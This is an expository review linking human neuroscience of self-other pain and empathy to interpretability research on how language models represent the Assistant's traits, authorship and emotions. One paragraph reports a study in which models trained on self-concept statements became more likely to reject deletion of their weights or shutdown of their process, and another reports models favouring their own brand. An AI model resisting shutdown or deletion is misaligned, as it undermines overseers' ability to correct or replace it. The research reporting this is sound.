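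Singer's team scanned the women with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. According to *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex became active both when the women felt pain and when they saw the signal for their partner's pain. The somatosensory cortex, which registers the location and type of touch, responded only to the women's own pain. The team concluded that empathy involves the emotional part of pain but not the sensory part.

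The overlap has held up well in meta-analyses. Claus Lamm and colleagues pooled 32 fMRI studies of empathy for pain in 2011 and found activity in the same core regions, which also respond to one's own pain. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, a later meta-analysis with 1,112 participants in its comparison of observed pain with no pain, again found the anterior insula and the cingulate among ten clusters of activity. Researchers agree that the same regions respond but dispute what this means, and Lamm's team wrote that their own results "reveal more differences than similarities".

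One problem is that these regions respond to much more than pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites a database of over 3,500 imaging studies in which the anterior insula and dorsal anterior cingulate are among the regions most often active, whatever the task. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* also reports extensive overlap in brain activity between empathy for pain and empathy for unpleasant but painless states. Activity in the insula could therefore reflect attention, alarm or general unpleasantness.

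A second problem comes from the coarseness of the scans. The smallest unit in an fMRI image is a voxel, a small block of tissue that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the scanner records only their combined effect. Suppose that a voxel contains two groups of neurons, one responding only to your own pain and the other only to someone else's. If we write the activity of the two groups as a pair of numbers, we get

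own pain = (1, 0)

another's pain = (0, 1)

The total is 1 in both cases, so the voxel looks equally active, but the cosine similarity between the two patterns is zero. Brain scans can therefore show overlap even when the representations are completely separate.

Activity in a region also doesn't establish that pain depends on it. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain. When the patient put a hand in icy water, the patient's reports, facial expression, withdrawal and bodily reactions were all those of a person in pain. The regions that researchers most often describe as holding the shared representation of pain were therefore not necessary for feeling it.

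### Decoding across self and other

A more demanding test uses the pattern of activity across many voxels. The mix of neuron groups varies from voxel to voxel, so two conditions can produce the same total activity but different patterns. Researchers train a classifier to distinguish a person's own pain from its absence, and then test it on trials where somebody else is in pain. If it succeeds, the two conditions must share some pattern. This is the same procedure as training a probe on the Assistant's trait and testing it on the user's.

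*Felt and Seen Pain Evoke the Same Local Patterns of Cortical Activity* (Corradi Dell'Acqua, Hofstetter and Vuilleumier, 2011) compared local patterns of brain activity in 28 women. In the anterior insula, the pattern for seeing another person's hand in pain resembled the pattern for pain in the woman's own hand. But the pattern for her own pain also resembled the one for unpleasant images that involved no pain. A commentary on the study, *Fine-grained analysis of shared neural circuits between perceived and observed pain* (2012), points out that the shared activity might reflect pain or only unpleasantness in general.

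A follow-up experiment distinguished between these possibilities. Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*, gave 19 women painful shocks and disgusting liquids that they had rated about equally unpleasant. The women also saw a companion receive the same treatment, and both of them received unfair offers in a game about dividing money. If the brain represents another person's pain as pain, a classifier trained on a woman's brain activity during her own pain should also detect her companion's pain, but not her companion's disgust. If the brain represents only unpleasantness, the classifier should detect both.

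In the left anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate, classifiers transferred from self to other, from pain to disgust, and even from a woman's own pain to her companion's disgust. They also transferred between unfairness and the woman's own pain or disgust. In the right anterior insula, classifiers could detect each kind of event when trained on that kind, but mostly failed when the person or the type of event changed. So the first two regions seem to carry a general signal that something is bad, while the right anterior insula seems to carry more information about what happened and to whom.

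We can reproduce this by adding a third number, for unpleasantness, to the earlier example:

own pain = (1, 0, 1)

another's pain = (0, 1, 1)

own disgust = (0, 0, 1)

If neutral events are (0, 0, 0), the direction trained on one's own pain is (1, 0, 1). Multiplying its entries by the matching entries for each event and adding the results gives 2 for one's own pain, 1 for another's pain and 1 for disgust. A classifier with its threshold at ½ would always label both another's pain and disgust as pain. Without a test on disgust, this would look like a shared representation of pain.

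The effects in this experiment were small. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured success with *d*′, a score that is 0 at chance. For classifiers that had to generalize both from self to other and between pain and disgust, three of the four scores in the two regions were at least 0.30. With an unbiased classifier and equal numbers of each kind of trial, a score of 0.30 means only about 56% correct answers. That is enough to show that something is shared, but much may not be.

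Krishnan and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion with patterns that span the whole brain. They applied heat of 46, 47 or 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people, and also showed them pictures of injured hands and feet, asking them to imagine the injuries happening to themselves. They used one pattern that earlier work had developed for a person's own pain and trained a new one to predict how intense people rated the pain in the pictures. The test was to tell the highest level of pain from the lowest in the same person, so guessing would be right half the time:

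| Pattern | High or low own pain | High or low pain in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| For own pain | 100% | 32% |
| For others' pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% differed significantly from chance. The correlation between the two patterns was −0.03 across the brain. Even within the parts of the insula and cingulate that responded to both kinds of pain, classifiers trained on one kind were right less than 54% of the time on the other. The pattern for others' pain relied more on regions involved in thinking about other people's minds. This supports a theory-like process more than a mirrored feeling.

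The two 2016 studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a weak shared signal for unpleasantness in small regions, while Krishnan and colleagues looked for a pattern of brain activity that tracks how much something hurts. A brain could easily have both a general signal for bad events and separate systems for one's own pain and other people's. Krishnan's team also acknowledge that their approach might miss shared activity, because they optimised each pattern for one kind of pain. Training one pattern on both kinds might have revealed more overlap.

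Later results make a complete separation harder to maintain. In *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020) trained patterns on a much larger sample of 238 people, who looked at injured limbs and at faces in pain. A pattern trained on limbs picked out faces in pain 69% of the time, and one trained on faces picked out injured limbs 78% of the time. The patterns also predicted pain from heat in a separate set of people. They did not respond to pictures that were upsetting but showed no pain, so general unpleasantness can't explain the whole result.

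Tor Wager worked on both this study and Krishnan's, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues trained their classifiers to separate painful pictures from harmless ones, while Krishnan and colleagues trained theirs on different amounts of pain. The brain may use the same code for the presence of pain in oneself and in others, even if it doesn't for the intensity. Likewise, a trait vector that separates cruel answers from kind ones need not measure how cruel an answer is.

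The degree of sharing may also vary between people. Up to a quarter of people say they feel pain themselves when they see others hurt. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, compared 40 such people with 25 who do not. Classifiers were less accurate for the first group at distinguishing trials in which the participant received a shock from trials in which the experimenter supposedly did. Averaging over all participants could hide this difference.

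Li's results also show that cross-decoding can mislead. The classifier trained on other people's pain performed no better than chance on other people's pain, yet it detected the participant's own pain above chance in all eight regions. Most likely, real shocks produce a much stronger signal than imagined ones, so even a poor classifier can pick it up. Successful transfer in one direction therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier has learned a good representation of what it was trained on. Researchers who test probes across the Assistant and the user should report all four results, one within each party and one in each direction between them.

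### Changing one's own pain

To test whether the brain uses what the two conditions share, researchers need to change people's own pain and see whether their empathy changes too. Overlap and cross-decoding cannot show this. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave people an inactive pill that they believed was a painkiller. In an fMRI experiment with 102 participants, those whose own pain fell also reported less empathy for another person's pain, and activity in the anterior insula and middle cingulate fell during both their own pain and the other person's. In another experiment with 50 participants, naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids, removed the placebo's effect on both pain and empathy.

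This is stronger evidence than a matching pattern, because something that reduces one experience also reduces the other. But a placebo works through belief, so someone who thinks a pill has dulled their own pain may judge another person's shock to be milder without using any shared representation of pain. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) also acknowledge in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* that the original experiments all came from Rütgen and Lamm's laboratory in Vienna and have not yet been independently replicated. Another group has reported similar effects with acetaminophen, an ordinary painkiller, though expectations may contribute there too.

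Braunstein and colleagues tried to prevent participants' beliefs about the drug from affecting the results. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, and told them that both pills were meant only to improve the scanner's signal. Participants then received electric shocks and saw a companion appear to receive them. Since naltrexone blocks natural pain relief, the researchers expected it to increase both the participants' own pain and their empathy.

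Instead, people on naltrexone rated their own pain lower and found watching the companion's shocks less unpleasant. The two effects were similar in size, at 0.43 and 0.36 standard deviations. Ratings of how much the companion was hurting fell by only 0.21, which was not statistically significant. The study doesn't establish that the drug changed people's feelings but not their judgments of others. A direct test of whether the drug affected ratings of self and other differently was not significant either.

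The experiment has other weaknesses. The drug had no clear effect on how long people could keep a hand in cold water, each kind of rating came from only five trials per session, and a technical fault made the brain scans unusable. The two ratings moved together, which is some evidence for a common mechanism, but the evidence would be stronger if they had moved in the direction the researchers predicted.

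The sharing may also not extend to the sensory details of pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) gave people a placebo and found no reduction in empathy that was specific to bodily sensation. This agrees with Singer's original finding that people share the emotional side of pain more than the sensory side.

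Animal experiments allow more direct interventions. According to the pain-research association IASP, Maria Carrillo, Yinging Han and colleagues at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience recorded from the anterior cingulate of rats that felt pain from a laser and also saw another rat receive foot shocks. The team also used a tone that the rats had learned to fear, to distinguish pain from fear in general. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* summarises this line of work as showing that some neurons encode both the animal's own pain and another's, and that switching off the region reduces a rat's distress when another rat is distressed. Switching off the region is the closest evidence here to steering, because the experimenters changed the activity itself.

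Intervention is the most informative of the three kinds of evidence, but it still needs controls. A drug might make every rating less extreme, or calm people in general, and so reduce ratings of one's own and others' pain without changing any representation of pain. To test for this, researchers can measure something unrelated to pain that should stay the same. They also need to check whether empathy changes while a person's own pain does not, which would be evidence for at least partly separate systems.

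### Judging character

The closest evidence on traits such as honesty and cruelty, as opposed to passing states such as pain, comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the middle of the forehead. In *A meta-analysis of functional neuroimaging studies of self- and other judgments*, Denny and colleagues (2012) combined 107 studies and found that judgments about oneself tended to activate lower parts of this area and judgments about others higher parts, with no sharp border between them. *Overlapping Functional Representations of Self and Other Related Thought* (2022) adds that a pattern classifier can distinguish thoughts about oneself from thoughts about others even where the activity overlaps.

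*Repetition suppression of ventromedial prefrontal activity during judgments of self and others* (Jenkins et al., 2008) looks for shared neurons by relying on the fact that neurons usually respond less to something they have just responded to. Bownds (2008) gives an example in *neuroimaging shows use of self thoughts*. If the response to "3" is weaker after "4" but not after "40", then many of the neurons that respond to 3 probably also respond to 4.

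Jenkins and colleagues first located a brain region that responded more when people judged their own personality than when they judged someone else's. Participants then reported their own opinions and preferences just after answering for themselves, for a person who shared their political attitudes, or for a person with opposite attitudes. Activity in the region fell when they had just answered for themselves or the like-minded person, but not when they had just answered for the person with opposite attitudes. Jenkins and colleagues took this to mean that people use themselves as a stand-in for others who seem similar.

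Simulation theory may therefore describe how a person thinks about some people but not others. But a like-minded stranger would probably give the same opinions as the participant, so the activity may have fallen because a similar opinion came up twice, without the self being involved. The experiment would have been more convincing if the similar person had disagreed with the participant on the specific questions asked.

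The same region appears to represent traits themselves. *The neural representation of competence traits* reports repetition suppression in the lower medial prefrontal cortex when people read successive descriptions of behaviour relevant to competence. Descriptions irrelevant to competence served as a control, so the suppression was not merely an effect of thinking about character. This is what we would expect of a trait vector on the general-concept reading, although a code that works for several strangers might not work for oneself.

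*Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability* also offers tentative evidence that representing others can alter the self. When participants worked out how much another person would value various options, their own preferences shifted. The shift was related to changes in how similarly the medial prefrontal cortex responded to their own values and the other person's. If something like this happens in a language model, playing or analysing a cruel character could affect the Assistant even without steering.

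### What carries over to a language model

Each kind of experiment on people has a rough counterpart in a model:

| Experiment on people | Counterpart in a model | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same region responds to self and other | The same layer or neurons respond to the Assistant's cruelty and the user's | They may respond to any hostile text |
| A classifier trained on own pain detects another's | A probe trained on the Assistant's cruelty detects the user's | Both may share a tone or topic |
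| A placebo lowers own pain and empathy | A prompt changes the Assistant's conduct and its view of others | The model may follow the instruction in both tasks |
| A drug or a disabled region changes both | Adding or removing a vector changes both | The vector may shift every answer in the same way |

A placebo is more like a prompt than like a steering vector, because it works through what the participant believes. Naltrexone is more like steering, but it reaches opioid receptors all over the brain, while a researcher can add a vector at one layer and only on one party's words. Model researchers can also record every number in the network, rerun a conversation with only one thing changed, and run thousands of trials, so they have much less reason than neuroscientists to stop at overlap or cross-decoding.

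Even with precise measurements, a single neuron in a network may contribute to several concepts, and a direction may combine several components, just as a voxel combines several groups of neurons. The model may also use a shared direction differently for the Assistant and for others. Jabbi, Bastiaansen and Keysers (2008), in *A Common Anterior Insula Representation of Disgust Observation, Experience and Imagination*, found that tasting, seeing and imagining something disgusting all involved the same part of the insula, but that its connections with other regions differed across the three. Similarly, a cruelty direction could lead to cruel words when the Assistant is speaking and to a wary reply when the user is speaking.

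Repetition suppression has no direct counterpart in transformers, because their neurons don't fatigue. Attention lets earlier tokens affect the activity at later ones, so repeating a trait may well change that activity, but it could just as easily increase as decrease.

The comparison between brains and language models is weakest in what counts as one's own state. Heat on the forearm causes a person's own pain independently of anything they think about pain, and experimenters can set the temperature to the degree. The Assistant's cruelty has no such independent cause. The model learns it from the same kind of text as the cruelty of a user or a villain, and processes both with the same layers. Some sharing between self and other is therefore much less surprising in a language model than in a brain, and is weaker evidence of anything like empathy.

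Simulating a decision "off-line" also works differently in a language model. A person can imagine Frank deciding to enter the café without moving. But a language model often imagines what a villain would say by writing the villain's words, and those words are the model's behaviour. The decision stays pretend only if the model describes the villain from outside, or if readers know the words are the villain's.

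Finally, the self in these experiments is always the same person, and always the one who feels the shock. A language model uses one network to process the user's turn, then the Assistant's, then perhaps a character's. The pain studies can therefore help us distinguish a general concept from one tied to an owner, but they can't distinguish "the Assistant has this trait" from "whoever is speaking has it". No experiment on people has had to separate those last two possibilities, because in people they always coincide.

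## How models keep track of whose words and traits are whose

If a trait vector encodes the Assistant's own disposition, something in the residual stream must distinguish the Assistant from everyone else. Some models do mark the Assistant's messages as distinct from other people's, but they don't necessarily store the Assistant's traits separately.

### A mark on the Assistant's messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested for such a mark by presenting the same 150 short, neutral descriptions as Assistant, user and system messages. They wrote the descriptions without "I" or "you". The versions differed only in the chat template, which changed the role name and, in some models, added a little formatting around Assistant messages. The models had not written any of the texts, so the experiment is about words that the conversation attributes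 to the model, whatever their style.

The researchers describe the residual stream at a given layer and token as

*h* = *c* + 1[role = Assistant] *u* + ε

Here *c* is the content of the message and any ongoing computation, and ε is everything else. The bracketed term equals 1 for an Assistant message and 0 otherwise, so *u*, which they call the self-index, is a vector that appears only on the Assistant's messages.

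If *u* is large, the user and system versions of a text should be close together and the Assistant version farther away. Each role's ratio is the distance between the other two roles divided by that role's average distance from them. If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the Assistant version is 4 units from each, the Assistant's ratio is 1/4 = 0.25 and the user's is 4/2.5 = 1.6. A layer has the mark if the Assistant's ratio is the smallest of the three in at least 80% of the 75 texts kept for testing, and a model has the mark if any layer beyond the first third of the network has it. Of 25 open models, 13 had the mark.

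Li and colleagues also asked each model who wrote the message. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for Assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models recognised their own messages, and all seven had the mark. If the two were unrelated, this would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. However, the threshold for recognition was low, since a model only had to answer "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for anyone else's. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed by answering "you" for 17% of its own messages and 5% of others', while gpt-oss-120b did so for 97% of its own and none of the others. Six models had the mark but didn't recognise their own messages, so the mark isn't enough for recognition.

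### Removing and installing the mark

Li and colleagues tested whether models use the mark by editing it in six of the seven models. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the Assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They removed the mark by giving an Assistant message the user version's values along those directions, and added it by doing the reverse.

After removal, the models claimed at most 7% of their own messages. Installation made them claim some of the user's messages. It closed 9% of the gap between the normal answers for the user's messages and the model's own in GLM-5.3-Flash, and the whole gap in two other models. Editing eight random directions changed the answers by at most 15 percentage points. The edited models could still report the last number in a message and multiply two-digit numbers with at least 93% accuracy, so the edits had not simply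 damaged them.

Another test uses a number-guessing game and never asks the model who wrote anything. One player, the setter, picks a secret number and the other guesses. The writer of one message then says they are the setter. If the Assistant wrote that message, the model should reply "Go ahead", and if the user wrote it, the model should guess. Two of the six models could not play properly, so the researchers left them out. In the other four, whenever an edit had an effect, it moved the model towards the predicted role. With the mark removed, gpt-oss-120b went from always acting as the setter to never doing so. But in Qwen3.8-27B without written reasoning, removing the mark changed nothing, and installing it changed the model's role in only 5% or 25% of games, depending on the system prompt.

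At least some models therefore use the mark to determine what to do next. The message identifies its writer as the setter, the mark shows whose message it is, and later layers combine the two. A trait could become the Assistant's own in the same way.

Formatting may account for part of the mark. All seven models that recognised their messages have templates that add something to earlier Assistant messages, such as an empty block where reasoning would go. When Li and colleagues left this block out for Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the mark remained in only 9 of 64 layers. But with written reasoning switched on, the model identified 63% of its messages as its own even without the block. Hiding the extra formatting from gpt-oss-120b had little effect.

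Gemma-4-31B is a useful exception because its template adds nothing. It showed no mark when the tested message opened the conversation, which is an unusual place for an Assistant message. When the message instead answered a user's request, the model showed the mark and recognised the message as its own. Whether a model has the mark can therefore depend on the conversation, so the count of 13 describes the result of one test more than a fixed division between models.

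### Recognising a manner of writing

A model might also recognise its own words by how they read. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier results on this were mixed. Some models picked out their own text better than chance, but in another set of tests, models simply chose the answer they judged best. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a less direct sign in the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token.

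The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to the same 20 prompts, written by itself and four other models. Its entropy was lower on its own text than on the others', and lower when the text was in the Assistant's turn. The two effects were separate, and the pretrained version showed almost no sign of either. The researchers also tracked the change through the training of OLMo-3 32B. After the model was trained on example dialogues, its own text lowered its entropy only in the Assistant's turn. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, its own text also lowered its entropy in the user's turn and without any template.

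"Own" can therefore mean what the template assigns to the Assistant or what the model would have been likely to write. The second meaning creates a problem for trait vectors, because an "evil" vector may partly encode how unexpected the text is. Evil answers are further from the Assistant's usual writing than kind ones, and G. and Lindsey found that text from the default Assistant produced the lowest entropy, while text from other characters produced somewhat more. Models also don't seem to have a single mechanism for recognising themselves. When Llama had to say whether someone else had supplied the start of its answer, it compared the answer with what it had stored while reading the request and did not use the directions for surprise.

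### Where models store descriptions of character

Identifying whose trait a message describes is a different problem from identifying who wrote it. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied the first problem with 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty, without naming it. They trained a probe to read every character's trait from the residual stream of Qwen3-32B at the end of each sentence.

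Bogdan and Lindsey's probe contains several classifiers and learns which one to use for which character. It was right 30% of the time with one classifier and 47% with two, compared with about 7% for guessing. One classifier specialised in the character under discussion and another in the character before, which they call the current-entity and prior-entity slots. The two slots use nearly unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. If Alice is patient and Bob is brave, the model can hold both facts on Bob's tokens, because "the current character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" are different directions.

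Models make only limited use of the second slot. When the researchers changed Alice's trait on Alice's own tokens, the model changed its answer about whether anyone in the list had that trait. Changing the copy on Bob's tokens did not have this effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait there. The copy did affect the model's answer about whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. So a probe that detects a user's cruelty on the Assistant's tokens might be reading information that hardly affects the reply.

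The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. A third slot held characters that the current speaker had described earlier, whether that was the user or the assistant, and neither party had a fixed slot of its own. This resembles the speaker-relative reading, and researchers have found emotion directions with a similar split between the present speaker and the other speaker. But the current-entity slot represents the character under discussion, not the speaker, so if a kind narrator describes a cruel king, the slot holds the king's cruelty.

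Finally, Bogdan and Lindsey had each party describe itself. The assistant would say "Me: I wake at dawn without alarms" instead of describing someone called Ryan. The same slots predicted these traits at the same positions and about as accurately as before. Bogdan and Lindsey also saw no special treatment of self-descriptions in Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-235B.

### How both results can hold

The self-index concerns the source of a message, whereas the slots concern the traits that a message describes. A model could mark a sentence as the Assistant's and still store "patient" in the same way for the Assistant as for Ryan. To see this, let *m* be 1 for an Assistant message and 0 for a user message, and let *x* be 1 if the message attributes a trait to its writer and 0 if it doesn't. We can then extend the formula to

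*h* = *c* + *xt* + *mu* + *mxw*

Here *t* is the trait regardless of who has it, *u* is the mark, and *w* is a component that appears only when the trait is the Assistant's. The self-index study tested for *u* using texts that didn't describe anyone's character. The slot study compared the Assistant's traits with other characters' and found no sign of a large *w*. The two results are compatible if *u* is substantial and *w* is small or absent.

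Other explanations remain possible. Bogdan and Lindsey tested self-descriptions in three models, none of which was among the 25 that Li and colleagues tested, so those three may lack the mark. A probe trained mostly on third parties might also miss a small *w*, because it could predict the trait from *t* alone. Finally, the self-descriptions came from a game in which the parties could describe either themselves or invented characters, and saying "I wake at dawn" in a game may not give the Assistant any disposition.

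The formula also shows why finding the mark *u* doesn't settle what a trait vector encodes. The usual pipeline subtracts Assistant answers without the trait from Assistant answers with it. Both sets carry *u*, so it cancels, leaving *t* + *w*. The same subtraction on user messages leaves *t*. A trait vector is therefore specific to the Assistant only if *w* is present.

### The Assistant as a point of comparison

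The Assistant can still have a special place among the characters a model plays. G. found that personas use it as a point of reference when judging whether they wrote a summary. The personas usually recognised their own summaries, but their judgments of one another's were asymmetric. The pirate claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries as its own, while the dragon claimed only 30% of the pirate's.

Comparing a summary with its true author's style could not explain such answers, and comparing it with the Assistant's style explained them better only for some personas. Among 23 characters tried as the standard of comparison, the Assistant ranked in the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive personas. For personas close to the Assistant, such as the librarian, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. G. found no standard that explains the Assistant's own judgments, even when using the pretrained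 model as the standard. G. suggests that a persona is a displacement from the Assistant, so the model can always get back to the Assistant but not to an arbitrary third character. This is speculative, and G. did not test it directly.

Evidence from inside another model supports the same conclusion. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) separated the activity of Gemma-3-4B into features and compared the default Assistant, four role-play characters and the characters in stories the model wrote. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four roles, which included a factory robot and a dog. With one exception, the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of stories. Steering with nearly all the trait features changed the Assistant and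 the role-play characters but not the story characters.

The main distinction in this model may therefore be between whoever is answering the user, including the dog, and the people in a text. A simpler explanation is that many of these traits require a listener. A character in a story has no user to comfort or help, so features for comforting and helping have little relevance there. Traits such as honesty or cruelty, which story characters can show as readily as the Assistant, would make a better test.

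### Preferences that follow an assigned identity

A single line of text can also change which self a disposition belongs to. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to put one of two names after each. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o did not reliably identify which model it was, and it showed no preference between GPT and its rivals. When the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, 94% of its answers favoured GPT over Gemini, compared with 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, except that identifying it as ChatGPT removed its preference for Gemini over GPT without reversing it.

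The effect extended to an invented model called Kingo, which the models couldn't have learned about in training. Mentioning a name wasn't enough to explain it, since the prompt "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the rival. When no identity was assigned, both models still paired words such as "me" with good words. The preference thus seems to attach to "me", with the prompt determining who "me" refers to.

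Lehr and colleagues argue that this isn't role-play, because adding an instruction to be neutral barely reduced the bias. That argument is weak, since people playing a part can fail to be neutral when asked. And if the Assistant is itself a character, there may be no sharp line between a model's real identity and one it plays. The experiments also measured only answers, so they can't show whether the preference depends on anything like *u*.

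Training can also change what "me" refers to. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on plain statements about what "I" means, without including any wishes or values. Models that learned "I am my weights" became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete their weights. Models that learned to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. The models' resistance to losing other things mostly fell, so the training redirected a protective tendency more than it created a general one.

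### What a trait vector could attach to

In a model with the mark, a trait vector could contain an Assistant-specific part *w*, but it could also change the Assistant's conduct without one. The vector might supply only *t*, the general trait. If it were added to tokens that already carry *u*, later layers could represent the Assistant as having the trait, just as they represent the Assistant as the setter in the guessing game. The vector would then encode a concept that applies to anyone, but its effect would depend on whose tokens it was added to.

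In a model without the mark, this route is less likely but still possible. The test shows only that the Assistant's version of a text differs from the user and system versions no more than those two differ from each other. The roles still differ, and later layers might use a small difference. The template also places an Assistant marker just before the model's answer, which could be enough to trigger a trained way of responding. Such a model would probably lack a lasting record that an earlier cruel message came from the Assistant and not the user. Its trait vectors could more easily attach to the general concept, the character under discussion or a response policy than to the Assistant's own character over a long conversation.

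Editing the mark would distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could put a cruel message in the Assistant's earlier turn and replace its mark with the user's, without changing the words. If the projection on the "cruelty" vector falls, the vector includes something specific to the Assistant. If the projection stays the same but the Assistant's next reply becomes kinder, the vector encodes the trait and the mark determines who has it.

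## Trait directions for the present speaker and the other speaker

Two studies from 2026, one on emotions and one on pain, varied the Assistant's state and the user's separately, which the standard pipeline for trait vectors does not do. Neither bears directly on honesty or sycophancy, but they offer the most direct evidence so far on whose state a direction represents. The emotion study suggests that it is the state of whoever is speaking. The first results of the pain study suggest that it is the Assistant's state, but the results after the researchers swapped the roles cast doubt on that interpretation.

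### Emotion vectors from short stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 12 one-paragraph stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. The stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations and dialogue without naming it, so the vectors derived from them could not simply encode the emotion word.

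The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is again a difference in means, between the stories about that emotion and the stories about all 171 emotions.

They then removed from each vector the directions along which activity varied most in emotionally neutral conversations. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

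Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, lie close together, and the vector for joy points away from the one for sadness. The vectors differ most along a dimension from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and another dimension runs from mild to intense ones. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an older study, the vectors' positions on these two dimensions correlated with the ratings at 0.81 and 0.66, respectively.

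The map shows that the vectors capture something about emotions, but it has little to do with whose emotions they are. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model that has only been pretrained and has no Assistant. The dimension of pleasantness appeared again, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation for intensity was 0.67, but only with all 171 emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. Much of the map already existed in the model's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers with which tokens enter the network, and the list for "grief" is the same no matter who is grieving.

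### Whose emotion, and on whose words

To test whose emotions the vectors track, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings should differ from the Assistant's. In one, a user tells the Assistant that AI systems make them nervous. The researchers measured projections onto the vectors at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of projections were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. Projections during the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. The "loving" vector became more active at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user felt.

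The same vectors therefore tend to reflect the user's emotion on the user's words and the Assistant's emotion on the Assistant's words, but not always. In another test, a user says that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active on the user's words in later layers. The user is cheerful and nobody in the conversation has expressed terror, so the vector must reflect the danger of the situation.

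The vectors can also represent the emotion of someone the text only mentions. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which two people have different emotions. When a passage mentioned the first person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active in later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This resembles the current-entity slot that Bogdan and Lindsey found for traits.

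Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track the "operative" emotion, meaning the one that matters for the next few words. This is usually the speaker's emotion, because a speaker's mood shapes what they say. It can also belong to a person under discussion or, as with the overdose, to no one in particular. The speaker-relative reading is therefore a good first approximation, but it doesn't cover everything the vectors respond to.

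### Four vectors for each emotion

These tests don't show whether the model also tracks the party who is not speaking. To test this, the researchers used the 2×2 design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote dialogues in which a person and an AI each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited person talking to a melancholy AI. The researchers then computed the four vectors for each emotion.

The vector for the Assistant's emotion while the Assistant was speaking was very similar to the vector for the user's emotion while the user was speaking. The two vectors for the party who was not speaking were also very similar to each other. But the present-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker vectors, even on the same words. The emotions were related to one another in much the same way within each set.

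Let *p* be the vector for the present speaker's emotion and *o* the one for the other speaker's. If the matches were exact, the two sums that isolate the Assistant and the speaker would be

Assistant part: ¼(*p* + *o* − *o* − *p*) = 0

Speaker part: ¼(*p* + *p* − *o* − *o*) = ½(*p* − *o*)

The speaker-relative reading predicts this result, but real matches are never exact. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 would still have 5% of their squared length in the part that differs between them, and later layers could be sensitive to that part. Sofroniew and colleagues say they cannot rule out Assistant-specific representations that their method missed.

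The researchers got much the same vectors when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogue as a story that the Assistant was telling. In the story version, all the words belong to the Assistant's turn, so the relevant speaker must be whoever is talking within the text rather than whoever has the turn in the chat template. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls such representations "relationally indexed", meaning that they mark an emotion as the present speaker's or the other speaker's without tying it to a particular character.

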